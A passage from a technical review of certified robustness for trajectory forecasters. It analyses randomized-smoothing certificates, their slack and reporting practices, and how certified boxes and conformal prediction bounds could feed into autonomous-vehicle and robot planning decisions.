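The definitions let every pedestrian's track change by up to r, but the theorem's radius limits the combined change across all tracks. If ten tracks each change by r, the combined change has length 3.2r, so a certified radius of 0.73 m covers only 0.23 m per person, or 8 cm per position when spread evenly over eight observed positions. To meet its definition in a scene with m people, TrajRS would have to divide the certified radius by √m.

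#### Radii that stop at a ceiling

The all-futures experiment reports one pedestrian track from ETH/UCY, with σ = 0.3 m. These are the certified radii in metres for four ADE limits:

| Forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

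The repeated 0.73 is the ceiling for 1,000 copies, or 2.43σ, because even a perfect count shows only that the true share is at least 99.24%. For MID on one Stanford Drone track, with σ = 3 pixels, the radius is 4.39 pixels at a limit of 40 pixels and 6.60 at 50. It then stops at 7.29, which is again 2.43σ. (The one-sided confidence bound that the paper describes would put the ceilings at 0.74 m and 7.39 pixels, so the software probably used a two-sided one.)

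A forecaster that does not use its input would reach the same ceiling whenever its fixed set of futures fell within the error limit. With 10,000 copies, the ceiling rises only to 3.17σ, or 0.95 m here. Doubling σ doubles the ceiling with no extra computation, which is one reason larger noise levels appear to certify larger radii. A stricter error limit would separate Trajectron++ and MID with less computation than more copies would.

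The other two rows are informative. MemoNet has the smallest radii in them, although it passed *TrajPAC*'s best-of-20 test on more tracks than any other forecaster. One track is not enough to rank the forecasters, but the result is consistent with a model whose best future is reliable while its other futures vary widely.

### Trimming the outliers

Acceptable forecasts can be defined as those within a set number of metres of the truth or those inside a chosen region. With a region, the guarantee concerns the probability that the smoothed forecast falls inside it. A plain average is a poor basis for this guarantee because one stray forecast can move it out of any region. If one of 100 forecasts puts a pedestrian a kilometre away, the mean shifts by 10 m. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi et al., 2025) derives a certified radius for averaging, but only for models with bounded outputs, and a forecaster's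 outputs are unbounded.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues remove the need for limits by trimming. They sort the n noisy outputs for each coordinate, discard a share α at each end and average the rest. The result is the mean when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half.

Suppose that each noisy forecast has a probability of at least q of falling within the accepted range for a coordinate. If no more than m forecasts fall outside, and the method discards m at each end, every remaining value is in the range and so is their average. The probability of this is at least

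$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}(1-q)^i\,q^{\,n-i}.$$

With q = 90% and 50 copies, discarding ten outputs at each end gives a 99% probability that the remaining forecasts all fall within the range, and discarding eight gives 94%. With no trimming, all 50 forecasts would have to fall within the range, which has a probability of 0.5%. The value q must hold for the altered track. For R = σ/2, a share of 96.3% on the recorded track ensures at least 90% after any allowed change.

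*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* objects that both methods centre the accepted region on the original model's forecast, although the car would use the smoothed one. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the smoothed forecast from one batch of noisy copies, centring the region on it, and then estimating the probability from a second batch.

Trimming doesn't solve the problem of the turning car. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* works through a case with the same 60 to 40 split, using 30 noisy copies and discarding 12 forecasts at each end, which leaves six. For the turning car, the average of those six would fall at the waiting position 58% of the time, at the end of the turn 2% of the time, and at one of five points in between, spaced about 1.7 m apart, the other 40% of the time.

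### Smoothing each kind of future separately

Clustered smoothing sorts the forecasts from the noisy copies into groups, such as "wait" and "turn". It trims and averages the forecasts within each group, then returns one of the group averages at random, with a probability equal to that group's share of the copies. For the turning car, it returns the waiting position 60% of the time and a completed turn 40% of the time.

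To certify the result, the evaluator draws a box around most of the forecasts in each group and assigns every other possible forecast to the nearest box. A fresh batch of noisy copies then gives confidence limits on the share of forecasts in each group and in each box. The event formula gives the most that a change of length R can move these shares. Following the theorem, the evaluator uses the shifted shares to compute, for each group, the chance that the random choice picks that group and that its average lies in its box. The sum of these chances, taken for the worst combination of group shares, is the guaranteed minimum probability that the output lies in one of the boxes under any allowed change.

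This bound can be far too low, partly because it treats the boxes separately. Suppose that 57% of the forecasts lie in the "wait" box and 38% in the "turn" box. With R = σ/2, these shares could fall to 37% and 21%, a total of 58%. But they can't both fall that far at once, because their total can't drop below 87%. The paper therefore warns that extra clusters can make the bound more conservative.

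The guarantee also assumes that the groups stay fixed. If an evaluator forms them on the recorded track, the certificate applies to a forecaster that keeps those groups when the track changes, not to one that clusters again on each new input.

#### The driving-simulator tests

The traffic experiments use TrajFlow, a forecaster that draws random futures, on the left turns in the L-GAP simulator data. The model receives ten positions and predicts the next 2 s. The noise acts on the acceleration and path curvature at each of the nine steps between the observed positions, so the certified radius isn't a distance in metres and can't be compared directly with the 0.1 m of Bahari and colleagues. A hand-written rule sorts the forecasts into "stay" and "go". This works at a junction with two known options, but not for a pedestrian in an open square, whose possible movements don't fall into a few known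 categories.

The certified results are lower bounds on the probability of landing in the boxes. They cover 20 inputs, and the boxes hold about 85% of each group. The bounds rise with more trimming and fall as the radius grows.

The headline improvement of 27% was measured, not certified. It is a reduction in Wasserstein distance, here the root-mean-square distance between two sets of forecasts under the pairing that minimizes it. Over 200 inputs, clustered smoothing averaged 3.80, which is 27% below the 5.18 for trimmed smoothing; plain averaging came to 4.70. The experiment measures the distance to the original forecaster's own outputs on noisy inputs, although the abstract calls this target the ground truth. A low value therefore means that smoothing kept the forecaster's range of predictions, whether or not they were right.

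The measure also favours clustering almost by construction. For the turning car, a single forecast at the mean is 4.9 m from the original 60–40 mixture and one at the median is 6.3 m from it, while two group averages with the right weights have a distance of zero. The median's larger distance also explains why trimming, which pulls the forecast towards the median, did worse than plain averaging.

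A more informative test looks at decisions. The self-driving car goes ahead if the smoothed forecaster gives a probability above 95% that the other car will stay, and the decision counts as risky if the other car actually went. Over the same number of inputs, 2.5% of decisions were risky with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with trimming. When smoothing merges the two futures, the forecaster often gives a probability near 100% that the other car will stay. A forecaster that never let the self-driving car go would score 0%, so interpreting these rates also requires knowing how often the car went ahead.

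These rates were measured on recorded tracks and are not guaranteed for altered ones. The event formula shows that, with R = σ/2, an allowed change to the track could lower a 95% share of "stay" forecasts to 87%. For a robust decision that requires the share to remain at 95% or more, it would have to be at least 98.4% for the track that the car observes.

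## Reading the gap between nominal and certified error

A large certified gap can have several causes. The forecaster may really be sensitive to noise, smoothing may have made it less accurate, or the proof may allow for shifts that never happen. Bahari and colleagues give the figures needed to start separating these causes for four pedestrian forecasters on TrajNet++, with R = 0.1 m and median smoothing over 100 noisy copies:

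| Forecaster | Original FDE | Smoothed FDE | Certified FDE | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 1.02 m |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.0 m | 0.86 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 0.91 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 0.95 m |

The last column subtracts the original model's FDE from the certified FDE. Social-Force is a set of hand-written rules under which pedestrians head for a goal and avoid one another, and the other three are neural networks. (Elsewhere, the paper gives smoothed EqMotion's FDE as 1.13 m.)

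Bahari and colleagues conclude from the gap that the models lack robustness. They see the same pattern in collisions. The smoothed models' ordinary collision rate, the share of examples in which the predicted path hits a neighbour's true path, is 8 to 11%. Their certified rate, the share in which a neighbour lies inside the guaranteed boxes, is 46 to 57%.

The certified collision rate is weak evidence of sensitivity, because a large box in a crowd will often contain someone. Smoothed EqMotion's final box covers about 2 m². In a crowd with one person per 5 m², a box that size placed at random has a one in three chance of containing someone, and each forecast has 12 boxes.

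### Three parts of the gap

Let $N_o$ and $N_s$ be the nominal errors of the original and smoothed forecasters, $W_s$ the smoothed forecaster's worst-case error and $C_s$ its certified error. Then

$$C_s - N_o = (N_s - N_o) + (W_s - N_s) + (C_s - W_s).$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by smoothing, the second is the smoothed forecaster's real sensitivity, and the third is the slack in the bound. For EqMotion the first bracket is 0.02 m, which leaves 0.93 m for the other two. The certificate alone can't determine how much of that 0.93 m is sensitivity and how much is slack, because very different forecasters can have the same box.

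Suppose σ = 0.2 m and the end points for the noisy copies have a standard deviation of 1.4 m in each coordinate. The 31% and 69% quantiles then lie 0.7 m on either side of the median, which gives an FBD of 0.99 m, the published value for smoothed EqMotion. A linear forecaster with ‖w‖ = 7 produces this spread, and a change of 0.1 m can move its end point by 0.7 m. A forecaster that picks a random end point around the same spot for every track produces the same spread, but its exact median never moves, so its sensitivity is zero and the whole box is slack. A deterministic network whose output jumps back and forth between neighbouring inputs would behave similarly.

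For the linear forecaster, a nominal error of 1.14 m in a random direction gives an average certified FDE of about 2.08 m, close to EqMotion's 2.07 m. About 0.70 m of the remaining gap would then be real sensitivity, and 0.24 m would be slack from the corners of the box. The published figures fit this split, but they don't rule out that nearly all of the gap is slack.

Some sensitivity to input noise is also unavoidable. The line fit is the least sensitive forecaster that is exact for every steady walk, yet even its certified FDE would be about 0.27 m above its nominal FDE if it had the same nominal error as EqMotion. EqMotion's gap is 0.93 m, more than three times as large, so the authors' reading is plausible, but the excess could still be slack in the certified bound.

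Attacking the smoothed forecaster would help separate real sensitivity from slack in the bound. If an attack raised smoothed EqMotion's FDE from 1.14 to 1.6 m, for example, at least 0.46 m of the gap would be real sensitivity and at most 0.47 m would be slack. Bahari and colleagues show such attacks only in example scenes, where the forecasts stay inside their boxes, as the theorem predicts. A better way to estimate the slack would be to measure how close the forecasts come to the edges of their boxes, averaged over many tracks.

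### How much of the gap can be slack

Tests on image models suggest the slack can be large. Cohen and colleagues computed a certified radius for each correctly classified photograph, then searched beyond it for a change that altered the label. They found one for 17% of the photographs within 1.5 times the radius and for 53% within twice the radius. For the rest, either no such change existed within that distance or the search missed it. For a linear classifier, such a change always exists just outside the certified radius.

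The contrast is sharper for object detection. Chiang and colleagues certified an average precision of 4% for their smoothed detector, against 32% on clean images, yet their attack barely lowered its recall. The attack was fairly weak, though. It took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image, while the detector used 2,000.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, attribute the gap between certified and measured robustness partly to cautious statistics. An image classifier may have 1,000 classes, and an evaluator who needs the confidence limits for all of them to hold at once usually divides the allowed risk equally among the limits. The paper reduces the number of limits by grouping unlikely classes. A forecaster's 48 bounds raise the same issue. They all come from the same noisy copies and tend to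 fail together, so giving each bound 1/48 of the risk is more cautious than necessary.

Better statistics do not explain the whole difference. Delattre and colleagues also blame certificates that ignore how smooth the original model is. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses related information, the gradient G of the mean-smoothed output. If C is the variance of the original model's outputs under noise, one output coordinate can shift by at most

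$$R\lVert G\rVert + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2\lVert G\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2}.$$

This bound distinguishes the two forecasters that had identical boxes. For the linear one, C equals σ²‖G‖², so the second term is zero and the bound is exact, at 0.70 m. For the random one, the gradient is zero and the bound is 0.26 m. A better bound on the same model can remove more than half of a certified gap without making the forecast any steadier. This bound is better only when R is small relative to σ. At R = 0.6 m and σ = 0.2 m, it gives 126 m for the random forecaster, compared with 4.2 m from the quantiles.

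Sampling error can make the published gap too small or too large. The certified FDEs in the table do not allow for the error in estimating quantiles from only 100 copies. If EqMotion's outputs were Gaussian, adding the 95% allowance for the final position's four bounds would raise its certified FDE to roughly 2.5 to 2.7 m. This increase of about half a metre would reflect the small number of copies rather than EqMotion itself.

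### The split measured on vehicle forecasters

In their smoothing study, Schumann and colleagues attacked both the original and the smoothed forecasters, which Bahari and colleagues did not do systematically. They computed no certificates, so the slack is unknown, but their results give the first part of the gap and a lower limit for the second. The figures below are for position noise with σ = 0.25 m and attacks that could shift positions by up to 0.25 m:

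| Forecaster and dataset | ADE added by smoothing | Further ADE added by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.00 m | 0.17 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 0.25 m | 0.20 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.23 m | 1.06 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.97 m | 0.08 m |

On rounD, the two smoothed forecasters have similar errors under attack, 1.41 and 1.58 m, but for opposite reasons. Trajectron++ is still sensitive after smoothing, while ADAPT is steady but has lost much of its accuracy. A single gap for each model would not show this difference. More smoothing or a steadier network might help Trajectron++, whereas ADAPT needs less noise, a different kind of noise or retraining.

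### The attack on the original EqMotion

Bahari and colleagues systematically attacked the original version of EqMotion on their subset of TrajNet++, but not the smoothed version. The original's FDE under attack was 1.73 m, and the smoothed version's certified FDE was 1.87 m.

The attack confirms that the original forecaster is sensitive. It also produces an error in that forecaster only 0.14 m below the certified error, so the guarantee is not absurdly loose.

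This 0.14 m difference is between two different forecasters, so it does not measure the slack. The experiment is consistent with a worst case of 1.2 m for the smoothed forecaster, which would mean that smoothing removed most of the sensitivity and that the slack is 0.67 m. It is also consistent with a worst case of 1.85 m, which would mean almost no slack and no demonstrated improvement over the original. The data support only what Bahari and colleagues say, that the two errors lie in the same range and only the smoothed one is guaranteed.

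A stronger attack on the original forecaster could show that smoothing lowers the average worst-case error. Assuming the certificate holds, the attack would have to push the original's average FDE above 1.87 m. That is only 0.14 m more than the published attack achieved, and the published attack may not be the strongest possible. The evaluator can also compare the two models on each track. If the original's error under attack exceeds the smoothed model's certified error, smoothing has provably lowered the worst case for that pedestrian.

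### Is the most accurate forecaster the least robust?

EqMotion has the lowest FDE in the comparison, but D-Pool has the lowest certified FDE. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. Attacks on vehicle forecasters support this as a general claim, such as those that reversed the order of Trajectron++ and ADAPT on rounD. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* also supports it. The models there fit clean data almost equally well, so underfitting can't explain their different errors under attack. The certified ranking of these four pedestrian forecasters is much weaker evidence for it.

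The top three certified FDEs differ by only 0.07 m, each comes from one choice of σ, and none has an error bar. Moving from the full test to the subset changed EqMotion's certified FDE by 0.20 m, almost three times as much. To judge a difference of 0.07 m between two models, an evaluator should compute the difference on each track and look at the spread. If the per-track differences had a standard deviation of 1 m, 0.07 m would equal two standard errors at about 800 independent tracks.

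A different choice of σ could reverse the order of EqMotion and D-Pool on certified FDE. At the smallest σ, smoothing raised the FDE by 1 to 6%, but D-Pool's FDE in the table is 8% above the original, so its row must use a larger σ. EqMotion's FDE is only 2% above the original. With more smoothing, its certified FDE could fall to about 1.95 m, slightly below D-Pool's 2.0 m. D-Pool might also improve at another σ, so the table does not show which model can achieve the lowest certified error.

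The plot of FDE against FBD is stronger evidence for D-Pool. At equal FDEs below 1.25 m, D-Pool has a smaller box than the other forecasters, while EqMotion and AutoBot have boxes of similar size. Comparing models at equal FDE controls for accuracy, but the slack in the bound may still differ between them. A model can have a smaller box because its forecast moves less or because the bound happens to be tighter for its noisy outputs.

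Each smoothed model's true worst case lies between its clean and certified errors. That range is 1.23 to 2.0 m for D-Pool, 1.14 to 2.07 m for EqMotion and 1.26 to 2.27 m for Social-Force. All the ranges overlap, so the certificates don't prove that Social-Force is less robust than the networks, although its larger boxes and the paper's account of its sensitivity suggest it is. To prove that forecaster A has a lower worst case than forecaster B, the evaluator needs a certified error for A below an attacked error for B. The ranking also depends on the metric, since Social-Force has the highest certified FDE but the lowest certified collision rate, 46%.

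### A forecaster with no gap and no use

A forecaster that always predicts the same point has no gap between nominal and certified error, because changing the input cannot change its forecast. Smoothing approaches this case as σ grows. In the first version of their paper, Bahari and colleagues note that at infinite σ the smoothed predictor always outputs the same values and has the tightest possible bounds.

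Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Take the two-point rule, but let it predict only a share c of the expected displacement. For a pedestrian who keeps walking at 0.5 m per step, with R = 0.1 m, the exact errors are:

| Share c | Nominal FDE | Worst-case FDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.77 m | 1.77 m |
| 0.5 | 3.00 m | 3.92 m | 0.92 m |
| 0 | 6.00 m | 6.10 m | 0.10 m |

The gap between nominal and certified error shrinks as the forecaster gets worse. Ranking these versions by gap would put the one that predicts no movement first, while ranking them by worst-case error gives the right order. The gap therefore helps to explain a certified error, but it is a poor score to optimise.

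The ratio of certified to nominal error is also misleading. For smoothed EqMotion, it rises from 1.8 with one predicted future to 3.5 with the best of 20, mainly because the nominal error falls.

Image classification has the same problem with a different score. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily large average radius if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies. In their example, half the images belong to each of two classes and σ = 1. They compare this constant classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image:

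| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The two classifiers swap rank twice, although neither one changes. The average radius also favours easy cases. Raising the share of correct noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% increases an image's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, about the same increase as raising the share from zero to 76%. An average radius over pedestrian tracks could likewise depend mostly on people who stand still.

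### What to report

Three studies of smoothed forecasters show how much the published information varies:

| Item | Bahari and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (*TrajRS*, best of 20) | Schumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | Total Euclidean length of 0.1 m | Curve over Euclidean radii | Up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, with limits on motion |
| σ | 0.08 to 0.4 m | 0.1 to 1 m on ETH/UCY | 0.25 to 1 m |
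| Noisy copies | 100 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Confidence | None | 99.9% per track | No certificate |
| Nominal error | Both models | Both models | Both models |
| Attack results over many tracks | Original model | Original models | Both models |
| Certified result | Mean certified FDE | Share of tracks certified | None |

None of these papers reports both attacked and certified errors for the same smoothed forecaster over a test set. Without both, readers can't bound how far the certified error exceeds the true worst-case error. The two errors should use the same tracks, metric and perturbation set. Papers should also report the nominal errors of the original and smoothed models, so that readers can see how much accuracy is lost by smoothing.

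R has little meaning without its norm, the number of observed positions and a statement of whose tracks may change. The certificate also depends on σ, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level. The report should state whether that confidence applies to one bound, one future position or the whole path. With enough copies, raising the confidence level only slightly reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify. With 10,000 copies, going from 95% to 99.9% lowers it from 3.4σ to 3.2σ. In *TrajRS*, the certified share of tracks likewise hardly depended on the confidence level.

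A mean over tracks is not enough, because the size of the box depends on the input. Sun and colleagues recommend showing the distribution of noisy accuracy instead of an average radius. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to show the distributions of attacked and certified errors over tracks, or at least the median, a high percentile and the share of tracks above the largest acceptable error. The number of tracks limits how high a percentile can be estimated reliably, since with 200 tracks only ten lie above the 95th percentile.

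The report should show the trade-off by giving nominal, attacked and certified error at several values of σ, because a single σ can unfairly favour one forecaster over another.

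## Using the bounds in a safety decision

A planner can take the certified box for each future step, enlarge it to allow for the pedestrian's body, and accept a path only if the car stays clear of each box at the time it applies. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses the same rule for the vehicle's own motion, putting a tube around the predicted motion and accepting a path only if every safety constraint holds throughout the tube. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) likewise tightens a planner's constraints to allow for a robot's deviation from its plan. A real car needs margins for both the pedestrian's motion and its own, because errors in the two can occur together.

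### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and, in the smoothed forecast, a pedestrian stops 1.5 m from the strip of road the car will cover. The car will pass the pedestrian in 4.8 s, after another 48 m. The planner requires at least 0.5 m between the strip and the centre of the pedestrian's body.

If the box extends 0.5 m from the forecast towards the road, its nearest edge is 1 m from the strip, and the car can keep its speed. If the box extends 2 m, it reaches 0.5 m into the strip, and the planner has to be ready to stop. Stopping 3 m short of the pedestrian leaves 45 m for braking, so the car can brake gently, at 10²/(2 × 45) = 1.1 m/s². But a full stop followed by a restart at 1.5 m/s² delays the car by about 8 s, even if the pedestrian never moves.

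The planner can also put off the decision. After 2.8 s the car is 20 m away and can still stop 3 m short by braking at 2.9 m/s². A new forecast then has to cover only 2 s, and its box is usually smaller. For the two-point rule, the box five steps ahead is 44% as wide as the box twelve steps ahead, so 2 m shrinks to 0.88 m. If the pedestrian is still forecast to stop at the same place, the gap is now 0.62 m and the car can pass without braking. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tests a contingency planner that postpones decisions in this way, by keeping several plans that begin with the same moves and separate later.

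The half-widths in this example are measured from the box's centre along each axis, whereas a bound half-diameter is measured from the centre to a corner. Smoothed EqMotion has an FBD of 0.99 m, so a square box extends 0.99 m towards each corner but only 0.70 m along each axis. If the road runs diagonally to the axes, the same box comes 0.29 m closer to the car. An evaluator can avoid this dependence on the road's direction by measuring each noisy forecast's distance from the car's path and smoothing that distance. The median theorem applies to it as to any other output, and only the bound on the road side matters. The planner then needs one bound per step instead of four, which also reduces the allowance for sampling error.

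### What wide boxes cost

Wide boxes are most expensive in a crowd. Take a robot 0.6 m wide among people with bodies 0.5 m wide, one per 5 m² and placed at random. The robot's centre has to stay outside a square around each person, whose size depends on the box:

| Reach of the box along each axis | Blocked area per person | Share of ground left free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.2 m² | 79% |
| 0.70 m (smoothed EqMotion, R = 0.1 m) | 6.3 m² | 29% |
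| 2.4 m (rough estimate for R = 0.6 m) | 35 m² | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the squares cover 71% of the ground. Randomly placed squares start to join into continuous barriers at about two-thirds coverage, so the free ground is already breaking up into separate pockets. With R = 0.6 m, which covers tracker errors of 20 cm per position, the robot has practically nowhere to go. A robot that must stay clear of every box would stand still where a person could walk through, partly because people make room for one another, which the boxes don't account for. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

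Excessive caution also lowers scores in driving tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores for driving systems on NAVSIM, where the system's output doesn't change what happens next, and on Bench2Drive, where the system drives in a simulator. Systems that put safety far above progress rank high on NAVSIM but lose points on Bench2Drive through timeouts and penalties for slow driving. Across eight systems, success on Bench2Drive had a rank correlation of 0.83 with NAVSIM's progress score and 0.45 with its collision score. Eight systems is a small sample, and Bench2Drive's designers chose the size of the penalties.

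### The person can leave the box

The main limit of a certificate is that it bounds the forecast, not the pedestrian's future path. A car on the road has only the noisy track. If the pedestrian's true track is within R of the noisy track, the box computed from the noisy track contains the smoothed forecast that the true track would have produced, but that forecast can still be wrong.

For smoothed EqMotion, the average final error on clean tracks is 1.13 m, more than the box's reach of 0.70 m. If the errors were Gaussian and equally large in all directions, a person would end up inside a square box of that reach, centred on the forecast, only about 32% of the time. With errors of the same size, the pedestrian at the kerb would end up in the car's strip about one time in 20, but the planner with the 0.5 m box would drive on every time.

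Because the certified FDE depends on the person's actual position, an evaluator can compute it only for recorded tracks. A planner therefore needs a separate allowance for the forecaster's ordinary error.

### Covering the true position with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides that allowance. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The evaluator runs the forecaster on K calibration tracks that played no part in training and sorts the K errors. For an allowed failure rate δ, the bound is the error at rank

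$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A circle of this radius around the next forecast contains the person's true position with probability at least 1 − δ. With 199 calibration tracks and δ = 5%, the radius is the 190th smallest error.

For Gaussian errors averaging 1.13 m, the radius would be about 2.2 m. Around the forecast at the kerb, the circle reaches 0.7 m into the strip, so the planner has to be ready to stop. If the evaluator calibrates only the error towards the road, the 95% bound is about 1.5 m. This bound just reaches the edge of the strip, so it still breaks the 0.5 m clearance rule but calls for less caution than the circle.

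The method works with any forecaster, but the new track has to come from the same distribution as the calibration tracks. The 95% is an average over situations. If four-fifths of the pedestrians stand still and the circle covers 99% of them, it can reach 95% overall while covering only 79% of those who walk. Calibrating separately for people near a kerb would help, if the calibration data include enough of them.

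A planner also needs the guarantee to hold along the whole path. To provide this, *JEPA-Shield* scores each calibration trajectory by its largest normalised error over all coordinates and steps. One quantile of these scores sets the width of the entire tube. For a pedestrian forecast, calibrating the 12 steps separately with the same overall 95% guarantee would require a 99.6% bound at each step and at least 239 calibration tracks, compared with 19 with a single score per track.

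If the calibration tracks come from the tracker that the car will use, their errors already include the effect of that tracker's usual noise. Bahari and colleagues stress that the conformal guarantee then depends on the noise in the calibration set, whereas a smoothing certificate holds for any noise within R. Heavy rain, a software update to the tracker or a deliberate attack could therefore invalidate the conformal circle but leave the certificate valid. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) handles unfamiliar situations by adding a safe fallback controller to a planner that uses conformal bounds.

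### Conformal prediction under altered inputs

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that, in image tests, attacks too small to see can push coverage far below its target. Several methods restore the coverage by combining conformal prediction with a worst-case bound. The bound can come from a network verifier or from smoothing (*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, 2025).

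Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) use verifiers in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*. In one version, they replace each calibration error with an upper bound on that error over the whole perturbation set, then sort these bounds as usual. This works because an altered track's error can't exceed the bound for the clean version of that track, and this bound is as likely as any calibration bound to fall at a given rank. For the linear forecasters at R = 0.1 m, every worst-case error is above the nominal error by 0.21 m with the line fit and 1.77 m with the two-point rule, so the radius grows by exactly those amounts.

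The same argument applies to the certified errors of a smoothed forecaster. If the evaluator sorts the certified FDEs of 199 clean calibration tracks and takes the 190th, a circle of that radius around the smoothed forecast contains the person's true position with 95% probability, even if noise of length up to R has altered the new track. If each of smoothed EqMotion's certified errors exceeds its nominal error by the average of 0.93 m, the radius grows from about 2.2 to 3.1 m. The car only has to compute the smoothed forecast, but the certified errors must include the allowance for sampling.

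The other version by Jeary and colleagues leaves the calibration unchanged and runs the verifier on each new input, so the car has to do the computation. They tested both versions on three image datasets and on regression tasks from reinforcement-learning environments, but not on pedestrian forecasting. Coverage exceeded its target in every case, and the regions were smaller than those from earlier methods.

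The first smoothing-based method uses a smoothed score that can change by at most R/σ when the input changes by R, and raises the threshold by that amount, as *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. Jeary and colleagues report that the method's guarantee was invalid because it left out the error from estimating the score with a limited number of samples. Boxes built from 100 noisy copies have the same fault if they include no allowance for this error. The corrected method often returned a set containing every possible answer until its developers refined it further.

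Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the estimate altogether. They add noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input, then run ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level. To keep 1 − δ coverage after any change of length R, the calibration level has to be

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

For 95% coverage with R = σ/2, that is 98.4%. The method needs one forecast per input, while the smoothing-based baseline needs 70 to 110 for regions of similar size.

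A larger radius requires a larger calibration set. With R = 0.6 m and σ = 0.4 m, the level is 99.92% and the evaluator needs about 1,200 calibration tracks. Reducing σ to 0.2 m raises that number to about 590,000. The guarantee also averages over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

| | Certified box | Conformal region | Robust conformal region |
|---|---|---|---|
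| Contains | The smoothed forecast | The person's true position, at a chosen rate | The person's true position, at a chosen rate |
| Input noise covered | Any within R | Noise like that in the calibration data | Any within R |
| People must behave as in the calibration data | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters even with a perfect tracker. If a new planner makes the car drive more assertively, pedestrians may react differently, and calibration data collected with the old planner would then no longer represent their behavior.

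### What the collision experiments tested

Collision rates need careful interpretation, even though they seem more relevant to safety than displacement errors. In the TrajNet++ tests by Bahari and colleagues, the certified collision rate (the share of examples with a neighbour inside the boxes) was 46 to 57%, compared with an ordinary collision rate of 8.0 to 10.6%. Both rates cover only pedestrians, not cars or robots.

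A neighbour inside a box means only that the certificate can't rule out a predicted collision. If an ordinary collision includes near contact between bodies, the boxes would need widening by the contact distance for the certified rate to be a strict upper bound. Counting how often a box overlaps the car's planned path would be more useful for a planner.

Smoothing lowered the ordinary rate from 9.4% to 9.0% for D-Pool but raised it by about half a percentage point for each of the other three forecasters.

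The crowd-navigation experiment by Bahari and colleagues does involve a robot. They recorded 5,000 simulated episodes in which an existing navigation policy steered a robot through pedestrians to a destination, and trained a model to imitate it. At each step, the robot predicts how the people around it will interact and then chooses its next move:

| Input | Collisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.1% | 0.272 |
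| Noise of size 0.2 | 21.0% | 0.230 |
| Same noise, with the diffusion denoiser | 15.1% | 0.263 |

The denoiser removed about three-quarters of the added collisions. But the experiment used neither median smoothing nor certified boxes, so it doesn't measure the value of a certificate. It also didn't compare the denoiser with a simple filter, although a Wiener filter had removed almost as much noise in the separate denoising test. The table has no error bars. If each rate came from 500 episodes, the drop from 21.0 to 15.1% would be about 2.4 standard errors.

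In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, a simulated quadrotor has to reach a goal through one of two gaps between obstacles. Its controller runs on 30 noisy copies of the quadrotor's observed state. The abstract reports 90% fewer collisions with clustered smoothing than with the trimmed average. In the one set of 100 flights described in detail, the original controller crashed 36 times, the trimmed version 41 times and the clustered version 10 times. That is 76% fewer crashes than with trimming, and the 90% may refer to averages over many such sets. Trimming did worse than no smoothing because averaging a path through the left gap with one through the right gives a path toward the obstacle between them.

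This experiment comes closer to testing a certificate. The researchers computed the guaranteed probability that a command stays within its boxes, and in a separate test they attacked the drone's observations at every step. Clustered smoothing maintained its performance under larger attacks than the other two versions did. But the guarantee covers one command at a time, not a whole flight. If each of 64 commands has a 99% chance of staying in its boxes, the chance that all of them do is only guaranteed to be at least 36%. A command inside its boxes can still steer the drone into an obstacle.

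Only the experiment measuring the certified collision rate uses certified boxes to judge the outcome, and it involves no planner. None of these experiments lets a planner act on the boxes and then counts both collisions and needless stops.

### Direction, timing and driving outcomes

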